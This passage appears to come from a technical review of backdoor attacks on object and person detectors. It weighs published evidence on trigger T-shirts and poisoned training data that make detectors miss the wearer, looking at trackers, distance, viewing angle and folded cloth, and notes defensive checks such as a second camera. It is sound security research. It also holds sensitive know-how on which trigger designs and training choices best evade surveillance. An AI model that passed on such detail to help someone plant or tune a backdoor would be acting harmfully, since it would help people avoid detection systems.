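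With so few videos per scene, one unusual video can dominate an average. Faster R-CNN's 58.4% average at the car park combines two high rates and a very low one, so it isn't close to the rate for any of the three videos. The averages also weight all videos equally, regardless of length, but this makes little difference. For YOLOv3, weighting the 16 main videos by length raises the overall rate from 97.9% to about 98.5%.

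### From frames to people

Suppose a backdoor has a success rate of 98% per frame and the person wearing the trigger is in view for ten seconds. At 60 frames a second, this gives 600 frames, and the detector finds the wearer in about 12 of them. If the frames were independent, the chance of staying undetected in all 600 would be 0.98^600, or about 0.000005.

Consecutive video frames are highly correlated. Someone walking at a normal pace moves about two centimetres between frames, so the network receives nearly the same image and gives nearly the same scores. A miss usually turns into a detection because of a change that lasts longer than one frame, such as the wearer turning or someone stepping in front of the shirt. Misses therefore come in long runs, and so do many detections.

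The detections are clustered in a few videos. About 70% of the frames in which YOLOv3 detected the wearer come from two indoor videos, which make up only 14 of the 179 seconds of footage in the 16 main videos. In 11 of the 16, YOLOv3 did not detect the wearer in any counted frame. If the frames were independent and the overall detection rate were the same, even a six-second video would have less than a 1% chance of containing no detections.

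Counting videos instead of frames also changes how the detectors compare:

| Detector | Average share of frames missed | Videos without any detection of the wearer |
|---|---|---|
| CenterNet | 99.0% | 12 of 16 |
| YOLOv3 | 97.9% | 11 of 16 |
| YOLOv4 | 98.6% | 9 of 16 |
| Faster R-CNN, altered training | 94.0% | 4 of 16 |

By frames, the altered Faster R-CNN looks nearly as vulnerable as the others. By videos, it is much less so, because it found the wearer at least briefly in three quarters of them. YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 also change places. (The two canteen videos would add two to each count.)

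The per-frame miss rate measures how likely the detector is to miss the wearer at a random moment. For an intruder alarm that goes off at the first detection, the share of people who cross the scene undetected is more useful. That share also depends on how long each person stays in view, so it means little unless researchers also report that time.

Clustering also makes the evidence weaker than the number of frames suggests. The one-stage detectors missed the wearer in all of the roughly 2,100 frames in the three car park videos, but as a test of whether a person can get through undetected, this is closer to three trials than to 2,100. Even if the true chance of getting through were only 37%, three successes out of three would happen about one time in 20.

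### What a tracker does with missed frames

Many systems act on the output of a tracker, which keeps a continuous track for each person or vehicle, rather than on single frames. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, examined what this means for attacks on self-driving cars. To filter out brief errors, a tracker starts a new track only after the detector has found an object in several frames in a row, and it deletes a track only after the object has been missing for much longer. Common settings are 0.2 seconds to start a track and 2 seconds to delete one, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames a second.

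An attack therefore has to succeed in about 60 consecutive frames to erase an object that the system is already tracking. A detector that finds the object once in every 60 frames can maintain the track. Jia and colleagues conclude that an attack needs a success rate above 98%, which no attack on detectors had come close to in 2019. This threshold holds only if the detections are evenly spread, because an attack with a much lower rate could also erase a track if it succeeded in enough consecutive frames.

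In the ten-second example, filmed at 60 frames a second, the same settings mean 12 frames to start a track and 120 to delete one. The effect of the 12 detections then depends on when they happen:

- If the wearer enters the scene with the shirt visible and the detections are evenly spread, no track ever starts, and the system has no record of the person.
- If a jacket covers the shirt at first, the system is already tracking the person when the jacket comes off. One detection every 50 frames is then enough to keep the track.
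- If all 12 detections come in a row, they start a track, which lasts about two seconds after the final detection.

Real trackers predict where an object will be next, and may fail to recognise it if it reappears somewhere else. Jia and colleagues tested digitally altered driving videos on a YOLOv3 without a backdoor. Hiding cars for fewer than 60 frames broke the track in up to about 25% of cases. They also note that real systems often wait fewer frames before deleting or starting a track, which makes tracks easier to erase and to start.

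Neither Ma and colleagues nor Qian and colleagues report results with a tracker. Even without one, reporting the longest run of detections in each video would help readers tell whether a tracker with given settings could have started a track.

### Measures that overstate success

*BadDet+* criticises how earlier studies of backdoored detectors measured success, mostly in tests with pasted triggers. One objection is that some researchers add the trigger to every object in a test set and treat a large fall in mAP as proof that the objects have disappeared. But mAP also falls if the detector draws extra boxes or puts boxes in the wrong place.

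Suppose an image contains two people, and the detector outputs four boxes. The boxes with scores of 0.9 and 0.7 are misplaced, and those with scores of 0.8 and 0.6 fit the two people exactly. When the boxes are ranked by score, precision is 1/2 at the first correct box and 2/4 at the second. Average precision (AP) is therefore 0.5, half that of a perfect detector, even though the detector found both people.

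*BadDet+* found the same problem in a 2023 attack by Luo and colleagues, which shrinks the boxes of poisoned objects to zero size in the training data. On COCO images with the trigger, only 44% of the objects disappeared from Faster R-CNN's detections and 29% from FCOS's. The attack often produced duplicate boxes and stray boxes near the objects instead. Yet mAP was below 5 for both detectors, which by itself would suggest that almost all the objects had disappeared.

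The success rate of a misclassification attack can be misleading because a detector may report both the attacker's false label and the correct one for the same object. In a COCO test of the misclassification attack by Chan and colleagues, Faster R-CNN gave the false label to 99% of the objects with the trigger but still detected 45% of them under their true class. The success rate for cloaking avoids this problem because a frame counts as a failure for the attacker if the detector places any correct "person" box on the wearer.

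Another objection is that many tests keep the trigger at one size and in one position. An attack by Cheng and colleagues hid 62% of objects from Faster R-CNN when the trigger was the same size in training and testing. When *BadDet+* scaled the trigger to each object, much as a real trigger looks smaller from farther away, the rate fell to 38%. Training with triggers of random sizes removed the difference. Random positions also made some attacks much weaker, as shown by the traffic sign results in the previous section.

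Even a careful digital test can overstate an attack's physical success. The attack proposed in *BadDet+* hid 93 to 98% of traffic signs, depending on the detector, when triggers were digitally pasted at fixed positions, but 60 to 85% of real signs with physical triggers.

Most of these objections do not apply to the T-shirt videos. Ma and colleagues counted missed people rather than relying on mAP, and they used a real shirt in both training and testing. The shirt changes size in the image as the wearer moves, and it folds and turns. It always sits on the torso, but it would in a real attack too. A weaker form of the objection about misplaced boxes still applies, because a box with an IoU below 0.5 counts as a miss.

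Qian and colleagues' strongest backdoor hid 81% of people in COCO images with a pasted trigger. In their nine real videos, where a person wore the physical trigger, the detector missed the wearer in only 36 to 78% of frames.

The T-shirt videos are limited in a different way because they may resemble the training images. The wearers did not appear in those images, but Ma and colleagues do not report separate results for new places.

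### Comparison with adversarial clothing

In the 2022 version of the T-shirt study, Ma and colleagues list success rates of 17 to 64% for several adversarial patterns, all against YOLOv2. They list rates of 90 to 99% for their own backdoor on YOLOv3 and YOLOv4.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) report both ends of the range for adversarial patterns in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*. Their own T-shirt achieved 64% indoors. The 17% is for an older pattern, designed for flat cardboard, which they printed on a shirt for comparison. It therefore shows how badly a rigid design works on moving cloth, but is weak evidence of what adversarial clothing can do.

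Some other differences between the tests favour Xu and colleagues, while others favour Ma and colleagues. Xu and colleagues used 24 videos of two or three people walking, some with places and actors that were not in the training footage. This probably made their test harder. But they also set the confidence threshold at 0.7, which makes it easier for a person to count as undetected. In their digital tests, a frame counted as a success only if the detector also found the person in normal clothes, a condition that Ma and colleagues do not mention. The published numbers are not enough to determine how much of the gap these differences explain.

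With Faster R-CNN, whether the backdoor outperforms the adversarial T-shirt depends on what the attacker controls. The T-shirt hid its wearer in 47% of frames on average, while the backdoor reached 14% with poisoned data alone and 94% with altered training. The videos again differ, but these figures do not fit a general claim that backdoors work better than adversarial clothing.

Xu and colleagues also measured how well their patterns transferred between detectors. In digital tests, a pattern made for YOLOv2 or Faster R-CNN worked on the other detector only 10 to 13% of the time.

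Adversarial clothing has also improved since these tests. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) point out that earlier printed patches could become far less effective when the viewing angle changed, so a study's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers filmed. They covered whole garments with a pattern meant to work from many directions. In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) reported an average success rate of 86.2% across several detectors for a camouflage pattern. They tested real garments separately, so this figure may not hold for people on video, but the gap in the 2022 comparison is clearly out of date.

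A fair ranking would require the same people to walk the same routes in an ordinary shirt, an adversarial shirt and the trigger shirt, with the same detector designs and confidence threshold. No one seems to have published such a test.

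## Distance from the camera

A trigger fills fewer pixels as its wearer moves away from the camera, so the detector has less to recognise it by. This is the main way distance affects a backdoor, and it makes a result in metres hard to interpret without knowing the camera and the detector's input image size.

### From metres to pixels

For an object that faces the camera:

width in pixels = focal length in pixels × real width ÷ distance

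The focal length in pixels measures magnification. It grows when the lens zooms in or when the camera records the same view with more pixels. A camera with a focal length of 1,500 pixels and frames 1,920 pixels wide has a horizontal field of view of about 65 degrees, similar to a phone's main camera. In its frames, a print 25 cm wide spans 1,500 × 0.25 ÷ 2 = 187.5 pixels at 2 m and 37.5 pixels at 10 m.

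Detectors usually work on a smaller copy of the frame. The YOLO models that Ma and colleagues tested take images of 416 by 416 pixels, so the software must shrink a frame 1,920 pixels wide by a factor of 4.6. If it keeps the frame's proportions, the print is about 41 pixels wide at 2 m and 8 pixels wide at 10 m. Its height shrinks as well, so it covers 96% less area at 10 m than at 2 m.

The table continues the example for a person 1.7 m tall. It includes an input size of 640 pixels, which Qian and colleagues used for YOLOv5.

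| Distance | Print width, 416-pixel input | Print width, 640-pixel input | Person's height, 416-pixel input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 41 | 63 | taller than the frame |
| 5 m | 16 | 25 | 111 |
| 7 m | 12 | 18 | 79 |
| 10 m | 8 | 13 | 55 |
| 12 m | 7 | 10 | 46 |
| 20 m | 4 | 6 | 28 |

Doubling the focal length enlarges the print in the image as much as halving the distance does. A larger input also helps if the original frame is sharp enough. Neither of the two main studies reports a focal length in pixels, so 7 m in one may not match 7 m in the other.

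### Why the print fades before the person

In the example, a person 10 m away is 55 pixels tall. At that size, the head, shoulders and legs form a recognisable outline, but a printed cartoon 8 pixels wide is a few blotches. The network reduces the resolution further. YOLOv3's finest feature map has one position for each block of 8 by 8 pixels, so the cartoon takes up about one position, while the person spans about seven from head to foot.

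The training data add to the difference. Public datasets contain thousands of people at all sizes in the image, so a detector learns to recognise people who appear small, but it learns the trigger only at the sizes in the poisoned samples.

The virtual tests by Qian and colleagues show the effect most clearly because they placed computer-generated people at set distances from the camera. The table gives the share of images in which YOLOv5 missed the person wearing the trigger. The counts in brackets are based on an assumed 24 images per result.

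| Distance | No backdoor | Ordinary backdoor | Strengthened backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0% (0) | 91.66% (22) | 100% (24) |
| 7 m | 0% (0) | 16.66% (4) | 83.33% (20) |
| 12 m | 8.33% (2) | 12.50% (3) | 79.16% (19) |

The assumption of 24 images is fairly safe, because with 48 images, some of the 36 rates from the virtual world would almost certainly have fallen between multiples of 1/24.

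At 7 m, the ordinary backdoor had mostly stopped working, although the clean detector found the person in every image. At 12 m, the backdoored detector missed the person in only one more image than the clean one. The fall from 22 images to 4 is far too large to be chance, even in such a small test. Between 7 m and 12 m, the result for each backdoor changed by only one image, which is no evidence of a further decline. The rates are also imprecise. If the images were independent, 20 misses out of 24 would be compatible with a true rate between about 63% and 95%.

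An approaching person could therefore leave a record even if the backdoor works well at close range. With the ordinary backdoor, the detector would find the person in most frames at 12 m and 7 m, enough for a tracker to start a track. It would stop finding them only when they came closer. With the strengthened backdoor, it would detect a distant person much less often, and whether a track started would depend on how the detections clustered.

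The clean detector's two misses at 12 m also show why distance tests need a baseline. *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras* (2025) reports that a person's distance, angle and height, and the light level, affect how confidently ordinary pedestrian detectors detect them. A fixed camera can have blind spots where the detector's confidence is low.

### Training with one trigger size or many

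A printed trigger keeps the same size relative to its wearer at every distance, because both shrink in the image by the same factor. An attacker who pastes triggers into photographs can therefore simulate distance by scaling each trigger to the person's bounding box.

Qian and colleagues compared scaling the trigger with pasting it at one fixed size. They trained YOLOv5 on COCO photographs resized to 640 by 640 pixels, with a poisoning rate of 10%. The scaled trigger had a success rate of 85.86%, compared with 50% for a fixed trigger 20 pixels wide, 39 to 40% for widths of 40 to 80 pixels, and 31% for a width of 120 pixels. The method hardly affected clean accuracy, with average precision (AP) for "person" staying between 74 and 76 throughout.

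The smallest fixed trigger worked best, and a likely reason is that many people in COCO photographs are small. A pattern 120 pixels wide would cover such a person completely and spill over onto others, so the network would learn little from it about a print on someone's chest.

Training with a single trigger size may also explain why the ordinary backdoor failed at 7 m in the virtual world. Qian and colleagues seem to have based that backdoor on the attack by Chan and colleagues, which Qian's team describes as using a trigger of fixed size. But *BadDet+* describes the same attack as scaling its trigger to the object, so the version Qian's team tested may be weaker than the original. The strengthened backdoor combined scaled triggers with training on deliberately distorted ones, so the virtual test can't show how much of the improvement at 7 m and 12 m came from scaling alone.

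*BadDet+* provides a cleaner comparison using "Align", the attack by Cheng and colleagues mentioned in the previous section. Align places triggers in the background of training images and leaves all the boxes unchanged, so the network learns to associate the trigger with the absence of an object. The original version uses one trigger size, and a modified version uses random sizes. The table shows the share of objects that disappeared when the test trigger had the original fixed size and when it was scaled to each object.

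| Detector | One size in training: fixed / scaled test trigger | Random sizes in training: fixed / scaled test trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 61.8% / 38.2% | 61.6% / 61.9% |
| FCOS | 56.0% / 33.4% | 53.1% / 55.2% |
| DINO | 50.7% / 32.2% | 78.2% / 79.9% |

FCOS and DINO follow the pattern described for Faster R-CNN. On each detector, the attack trained with one trigger size lost more than a third of its success when the size varied. On DINO, training with random sizes helped even when the test trigger had the original size, but clean mAP fell from 44 to 38.

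These tests leave out the most distant objects. The trigger in *BadDet+* is a tenth as wide as the object's shorter side, and the researchers discarded triggers smaller than 4 pixels, which excluded objects whose shorter side was less than 40 pixels. If the camera in the example produced a picture 640 pixels wide, a person half a metre wide would fall below that limit at about 6 m.

In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested much larger changes in size on the transformer detector DETR. They trained a backdoor with a trigger 50 pixels wide in the corner of the image, which made the detector label every object as a person. When the trigger replaced the pixels beneath it, the attack succeeded 87% of the time at the trained size, about 70% at 100 pixels and less than 10% at 10 pixels. A physical object that appeared 50 pixels wide would appear 100 pixels wide at half the distance and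 10 pixels wide at five times the distance. They attribute the low success rate at 10 pixels to the network reducing the image's resolution, which tends to erase very small triggers.

One attack trains with triggers of many sizes and positions, using photographs of a mug from several angles. In a disappearance test, it succeeded in 98% of cases with both 50-pixel and 70-pixel triggers, while a simpler attack fell from 97% at 50 pixels to 87% at 70. A 70-pixel trigger corresponds to a closer object, so this comparison does not show that the attack works from farther away. The triggers were also pasted into the images rather than filmed in the scene.

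Raj and Arora varied the trigger's size relative to the object in tests on vehicles with open-vocabulary detectors. They report a disappearance rate of 100% even when the trigger was only a twentieth as wide as the object. These results are not evidence about distance, because moving away from a camera shrinks the trigger and the object together.

### Videos that cover a range of distances

In the T-shirt videos by Ma and colleagues, the attack success rate hardly falls with distance. The third column of the table gives the lowest rate against any of the three one-stage detectors in any video of the scene. The last column gives the average rate against CenterNet after further training, which is explained below.

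| Scene (number of videos) | Distance | Lowest success rate | CenterNet after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving camera (1) | 0–1 m | 99.8% | 100% |
| Indoors, seated (3) | 1–2 m | 82.9% | 100% |
| Canteen (2) | under 4 m | 100% | not reported |
| Corridor (1) | 0–5 m | 91.4% | 67.7% |
| Open ground (5) | 0–7 m | 96.4% | 70.8% |
| Car park entrance (3) | 0–8 m | 100% | 77.8% |
| Basketball court (3) | 1–10 m | 98.3% | 67.1% |

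The lowest rate comes from an indoor video in which the wearer sat one or two metres from the camera and turned around. YOLOv3 and CenterNet missed the wearer in every counted frame on the basketball court, at distances of up to 10 metres. Their training included the 50 extra dim and distant images.

A success rate averaged over a walk can obscure failures at particular distances, but a higher average leaves room for fewer failures. If the wearer walks towards the camera at a steady speed, from 10 m to 1 m, and the success rate is 98%, the failures take up 2% of the walk, or 18 cm in total. Even if they all happened at the far end, the backdoor would still work at every distance up to 9.8 m. But a rate of 67% could mean that the backdoor always works within 7 m and never beyond, or that it works two thirds of the time at every distance.

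This calculation assumes an even walk, but the people on the basketball court moved back and forth. "Up to 10 m" is the farthest distance, and Ma and colleagues do not report how much time the wearer spent there or how many of those frames they counted. If the wearer was mostly 3 m away, a rate of 99% would be weak evidence that the backdoor works at 10 m. A rate of 100% is stronger evidence because the backdoor worked in every counted frame, including any from the far end.

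Distance also changes along with other conditions. At the car park entrance, people walked up a ramp from a dark area into the light, so the frames where they were farthest from the camera were also the darkest. If the success rate had fallen at the greatest distance, the video could not have shown whether distance or darkness caused the drop.

An error of a few pixels in a box's position also lowers its IoU more at long range. In the example, a person half a metre wide is about 81 pixels across at 2 m and 16 pixels at 10 m. If the detector draws a box of the right size 6 pixels too far to one side, its IoU with the true box is 0.86 at 2 m but only 0.45 at 10 m. The box at 10 m counts as a miss under the 0.5 rule, although it still marks the person.

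Further training weakened the backdoor much more in videos where the wearer was farther from the camera. To simulate a user adding two object classes, Ma and colleagues trained a backdoored CenterNet on images that included elephants and stop signs. The attack's average success rate fell from 99% to 79%. It stayed at 100% in all four videos where the wearer was never more than 2 m away, but averaged 71% in the other 12, ranging from 53 to 95%.

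This suggests that a small trigger loses its effect first when a user retrains the model, but the evidence is limited because the four close videos were also all indoors and showed only two or three people. Beyond 2 m, the rate did not fall steadily with distance. It was higher at the car park entrance than in the corridor, where the wearer was closer.

The two studies differ greatly at 7 m, with about 17% for the ordinary backdoor in the virtual world and at least 96% in each of the open-ground videos. Pixel counts alone probably don't explain the difference. YOLOv5 had the larger input, so its trigger would have filled more pixels with similar cameras and prints.

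Training is a more likely explanation. Ma and colleagues trained on photographs of people wearing the shirt, so the print was always the right size for the person. Their trigger also included the shirt's colour, which covers a much larger area than the print and survives shrinking better than fine detail. Differences in the detectors and in how the researchers counted frames may also have contributed.

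A blue shirt with a different print might cloak its wearer by accident at long range, because a detector may have trouble distinguishing a bear from another picture when the print is only 8 pixels wide. A plain blue back did not hide the wearer in the car park video, which covered distances up to 8 m. Ma and colleagues do not give distances for their videos of blue shirts with other prints. Testing those shirts at 10 m would show whether the detector misses more bystanders at long range.

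### Longer distances and raised cameras

The longest distances for worn triggers in the two main studies are 12 m in the virtual world and 10 m on video. No one seems to have published success rates for a worn trigger at longer distances, or from a camera mounted at a known surveillance height. Ma and colleagues compare their car park scene to a surveillance camera's view, but they filmed it with a phone and do not give the phone's height.

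Tests of adversarial clothing have gone somewhat farther. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes tests with groups of two to four people at 2 to 15 m, indoors and outdoors. In *AdvSerial* (2026), a study of adversarial attacks on pedestrian detectors, cameras were mounted 3 m high indoors and 5 m high outdoors, and the distance tests used the higher position. Neither paper tested a backdoor, but both show that distance tests do not require unusual equipment or locations. Santos's review, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026), still lists robustness to distance among the field's unresolved gaps.

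Some backdoors do not require the trigger to be near the person. *Detector Collapse* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes one that hides every object in the image when the trigger appears anywhere in view. The researchers found that triggers with a fixed pattern rarely worked in real scenes, so they used natural objects such as a basketball and varied their appearance in training. With this kind of backdoor, the trigger's distance from the camera matters rather than the person's, so a ball close to the camera could hide a person far away.

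Raising the camera rules out the shortest distances to a worn trigger, where the evidence for cloaking is strongest. A camera 5 m above the ground is always at least 3.7 m from a print worn at a height of 1.3 m. If the wearer stands 3 m from the foot of the camera pole, the print is about 4.8 m from the lens. With the focal length and 416-pixel input from the example, the print would be about 17 pixels wide, and the steep viewing angle would also make it look shorter.

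## Viewing angle, body movement and folded cloth

When the wearer of a printed T-shirt turns away from the camera, the print looks narrower (foreshortening), and the body hides part of it (self-occlusion). Movement also folds the cloth, which bends the print and hides strips of it in creases. Most published tests mix these three effects, but simple geometry gives a rough estimate of the first two.

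### How much of the print a camera can see

For a flat print:

width in the image = width when seen from the front × cos(angle)

The viewing angle is how far the wearer has turned away from the camera. A 30-degree turn reduces the print's width in the image to 87%, and a 60-degree turn reduces it to half. The height stays the same, so a 60-degree turn also halves the print's area. Doubling the distance from the camera reduces the area by three quarters.

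On a curved chest, one edge of the print also disappears around the side as the person turns. If the chest is a cylinder 30 cm across and the print is 25 cm wide, measured along the cloth, the far edge starts to go out of sight at about 42 degrees and the whole print is hidden at about 138 degrees.

| Turn | Width, flat print | Width, print on a round chest | Part of the round print out of sight |
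|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 30° | 87% | 87% | 0% |
| 60° | 50% | 53% | 19% |
| 90° | 0% | 22% | 50% |
| 120° | 0% | 3% | 81% |

A real chest is flatter than a cylinder, so the true widths probably lie between the two columns. The arms can hide more of the print.

A raised camera shortens the print in the same way. In the previous section's example, with the camera 5 m up and the wearer 3 m from the pole, the print would look about 63% as tall as from straight ahead. The angles in the two main studies describe only left and right turns, so they do not cover this case.

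### Virtual tests at three angles

Qian and colleagues rotated computer-generated people by set angles in their virtual world. The table shows how often YOLOv5 missed the person wearing the trigger. The counts in brackets are again based on an assumed 24 images per result.

| Angle | No backdoor | Ordinary backdoor | Strengthened backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0% (0) | 91.66% (22) | 100% (24) |
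| 30° | 0% (0) | 20.83% (5) | 75.00% (18) |
| 60° | 0% (0) | 4.16% (1) | 29.16% (7) |

The clean detector found the person in every image, so the misses in the other columns come from the backdoors. The strengthened backdoor's fall from 18 images to 7 is too large to be chance. The ordinary backdoor had mostly failed by 30 degrees, and its further fall from 5 images to 1 could be chance.

The loss of trigger pixels, which Qian and colleagues give as the reason for the decline, cannot be the main reason at 30 degrees. The results at 0 degrees match those at 2 m in the distance tests, so the person probably stood about 2 m from the camera in the angle tests too. At that distance, a turn of 30 degrees narrows the print about as much as moving back to 2.3 m would. Yet the turn weakened the ordinary backdoor nearly as much as moving back to 7 m, where the print loses 71% of its width and also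 shrinks in height.

The training images explain this better. The researchers pasted the trigger onto photographs as a flat picture that faced the camera even when the person did not. When a person turns, the printed trigger looks narrower and moves towards the edge of the body, and the ordinary backdoor was trained on few or no examples of either change. The strengthened backdoor was probably trained on some narrowed triggers, because the researchers scaled its trigger to each person's box, and people in profile have narrower boxes. Its training on distorted triggers may also have helped.

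These results matter for cameras beside a path. Suppose the wearer walks straight ahead, past a camera 3 m to one side. The camera views the print at 30 degrees when the wearer is 6 m away, at 60 degrees when the wearer is 3.5 m away, and at 90 degrees as the wearer passes. The angle therefore gets worse as the print gets larger in the image. If the virtual results carried over, the ordinary backdoor would rarely work anywhere on this walk, and the strengthened one would work best at a distance.

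In their real videos, Qian and colleagues also found that the attack succeeded more often at narrow angles than at wide ones, but they give no figures by angle.

### Turning people and a moving camera

Ma and colleagues' T-shirt backdoor worked much better at wide angles. In two indoor videos, a seated wearer turned in front of the camera. In another, the wearer stood still while the camera moved about 210 degrees around them, from behind to in front. The table also includes the three open-ground videos in which the wearer turned. Figures are attack success rates in percent, and the Faster R-CNN is the one whose training was altered.

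| Video | Distance | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | CenterNet | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wearer turns about 150° and back | 1–2 m | 88.63 | 100 | 100 | 84.98 |
| Wearer turns a full circle | 1–2 m | 82.87 | 96.88 | 100 | 84.42 |
| Camera swings around the wearer | 0–1 m | 100 | 99.76 | 100 | 97.41 |
| Open ground, turns up to 45° | 0–7 m | 100 | 100 | 98.41 | 97.54 |
| Open ground, turns up to 60° | 0–7 m | 96.86 | 97.24 | 96.36 | 92.10 |
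| Open ground, turns up to 90° | 0–7 m | 99.60 | 99.70 | 97.09 | 89.75 |

In the other two open-ground videos, the wearer faced the camera throughout, and none of the three one-stage detectors found the wearer in any counted frame. Viewing angle therefore seems to have had a small effect.

YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN missed the wearer more often when the camera moved than when the wearer turned. Ma and colleagues attribute the high miss rates with the moving camera to its being closer to the wearer. The difference might also mean that moving cloth weakens the backdoor, because a shirt hardly changes shape when its wearer stands still.

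### Frames in which the print was out of sight

The meaning of these rates depends on whether they include frames that show only the wearer's back. In the car park video that shows only the back view, the detector failed to find the wearer in just 5 of 661 frames (0.8%), which ordinary misses could explain. Ma and colleagues do not name the detector used. They state that the detectors also found the wearer in the turning videos whenever the bear was out of sight. This is consistent with CenterNet's 100% rates only if those rates exclude such frames.

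The published percentages offer a way to check, because only certain numbers of frames can produce them. For the full circle, the study reports five different rates between 0 and 100% across its experiments. The only total below 400 frames that fits all five is 321. The same calculation for the other videos gives:

| Video | Listed length | Frames that fit the rates | Length of those frames at 60 per second |
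|---|---|---|---|
| Wearer turns about 150° and back | 8 s | 466 | 7.8 s |
| Wearer turns a full circle | 6 s | 321 | 5.4 s |
| Camera swings around the wearer | 14 s | 424, 848 or 849 | 7.1 or 14.1 s |
| Open ground, turns up to 90° | 22 s | 995 | 16.6 s |

The count seems to leave out about a quarter of the open-ground video, possibly because the print was not visible in those frames. If YOLOv3 found the wearer in all of them, the attack's success rate over the whole video would be 75% instead of 99.6%.

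In the two indoor videos, by contrast, the count covers nearly all of the footage, leaving out at most a brief view of the wearer's back. YOLOv3 detected the wearer for about 0.9 seconds in each video, which might be when the print was out of sight. CenterNet never detected the wearer. Unless the researchers cut exactly the frames without a visible print, CenterNet must have missed the wearer from behind as well, contrary to their description.

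The success rate for the moving-camera video is ambiguous because the researchers may have counted the whole video, every second frame, or only the half in which the print was visible. In the last case, the rate over the whole video could be as low as 50%.

The high rates are therefore good evidence that the backdoor works at oblique angles, but weak evidence that it hides someone who turns around. The back-view video suggests that adding a second camera on the opposite side would be a simple precaution against a trigger printed only on the front of a shirt. When one camera has a clear view of the print, the other films the wearer's back. This would not help against a garment with the trigger on both sides.

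### Modelling folded cloth

Researchers first studied the effect of folds in detail for adversarial clothing, where the pattern has to keep working as the cloth moves. They had designed early cardboard patches to handle changes in size, rotation and brightness, which don't bend a pattern the way a fold does.

Xu and colleagues measured the bending directly by printing a checkerboard on a T-shirt and filming people moving in it. They collected 2,003 frames across 40 short videos. Software located the corners of the squares, in a grid of up to 8 by 16, and matched them between pairs of frames. The movement of each corner showed how the cloth had shifted at that point.

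To estimate the shift between the corners, they used a thin plate spline, a formula for a smooth warp that passes through known points. For a point at (x, y), the shift in one direction is:

a₀ + a₁x + a₂y + Σ cᵢ U(rᵢ), where U(r) = r² log r

Here rᵢ is the distance from the point to corner i. The first three terms move, stretch or slant the whole print, and the sum bends it locally. The values of a and c come from fitting the formula to the measured corners, once for horizontal shifts and once for vertical ones. Xu and colleagues then applied many of these warps to their pattern while optimising it, so that it would work on folded cloth.

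Including the warps raised the average success rate on real videos from 37% to 57% against YOLOv2, and from 26% to 47% against Faster R-CNN. Posture still made a large difference. With the wearer facing the camera from 1 to 2 m away, the shirt succeeded in 63% of frames when the person ran in place, 53% when they crouched and 32% when they sat. Xu and colleagues attribute the low success rate for sitting to the body covering more of the pattern. The shirt worked well up to a viewing angle of about 20 degrees, but its success rate fell sharply at 30 degrees.

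Warping a flat picture cannot represent the far side of a body, so later studies modelled clothes in 3D. Hu, Chu and colleagues optimised camouflage patterns on 3D models of garments in *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (2023). They combined thin plate splines with a method for projecting the pattern onto the garment's surface, then had the printed fabric made into T-shirts and trousers. The pattern covers the whole outfit, so part of it faces the camera from every side.

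Wang and colleagues built their camouflage from small tiles to make it less vulnerable to folds and partial covering. They argue that these can spoil a pattern optimised as a whole, because it depends on staying intact, whereas each tile can keep some of its effect. They optimised the tiles on a 3D human model viewed from varying directions and distances.

Movement still reduces the effect of adversarial clothing. In *3D Invisible Cloak*, Xue, He and colleagues (2025) modelled wrinkles, curvature and partial covering, and printed the result on real clothes. The clothes succeeded in 100% of static physical tests against both YOLOv5 and YOLOv2, but in dynamic tests they succeeded 84% of the time against YOLOv5 and 77% against YOLOv2.

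### Why a learned trigger may tolerate folds better

Folds may matter less for a backdoor, because the detector can learn what a folded trigger looks like. Ma and colleagues took their poisoned images from videos of people wearing the shirt, so the images probably included natural creases, with no need to model the cloth. The trigger also includes the shirt's colour, which folds do not change much.

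The best evidence on body movement and folded cloth comes from a video in which the wearer stood up and sat down again about 1 m from the camera. The wearer faced the camera throughout, so the cloth and posture changed but the viewing angle did not. YOLOv3 and CenterNet missed the wearer in every frame. YOLOv4 missed them in 87.35% of frames, its lowest rate in any of the 16 videos, so the movement may have had some effect. All three rates are far above the 32% for a seated person wearing the adversarial T-shirt of Xu and colleagues, though the detectors and footage differ. In the 2022 version of their study, Ma and colleagues also claim success with a distorted or partly covered print, but they support this with example images rather than separate success rates.

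A detector that has learned a trigger may still fail to recognize it on folded cloth. Qian and colleagues trained on flat pasted pictures, then tested a real T-shirt with unavoidable folds. Their ordinary backdoor caused misses in only 3 to 22% of real frames, and both backdoors did much worse than in virtual images at close range. The real videos also varied in distance, angle and weather, so it is unclear how much of the drop the folds caused. Comparing the same print on a stiff board and a loose shirt, at the same distance and angle, would test this directly, but no one seems to have published such a test for a backdoor.

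### Training on many views of an object

An attacker can also prepare a backdoor for changes in viewing angle by training the detector on many views of the trigger. For DETOUR, Liu and colleagues photographed a real mug, their trigger, from different angles. They cut the mug out of the photographs and pasted the different views at random sizes and positions into COCO images used to train a DETR detector. For the disappearance attacks, they poisoned 70% of the training images, compared with 3% in the T-shirt study.

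The backdoor was tested by pasting the mug at points 50 pixels apart across each image, with a randomly chosen view of the mug at each point. The table shows the average success rate over all positions. The simpler attack always had its trigger in the same corner during training.

| Goal | Trigger size | DETOUR | Simpler attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide all objects of one class | 50 pixels | 99.4% | 9.7% |
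| Hide all objects of one class | 70 pixels | 91.5% | 9.8% |
| Hide every object | 50 pixels | 90.6% | 16.2% |
| Hide every object | 70 pixels | 85.2% | 13.4% |

These results show that the backdoor can work with a mixture of views, but Liu and colleagues do not report success rates by view, so it is unclear how well it works at any particular angle. Trigger position probably explains most of the gap between the attacks, because the simpler attack succeeded in more than 85% of cases when the trigger was in its usual corner.

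The study had no human subjects, and all its tests were digital. A mug is also an easier object than a T-shirt because it does not fold and its outline, apart from the handle, stays much the same as it turns. A print on the front of a T-shirt cannot be seen from behind, and more training views cannot change that.

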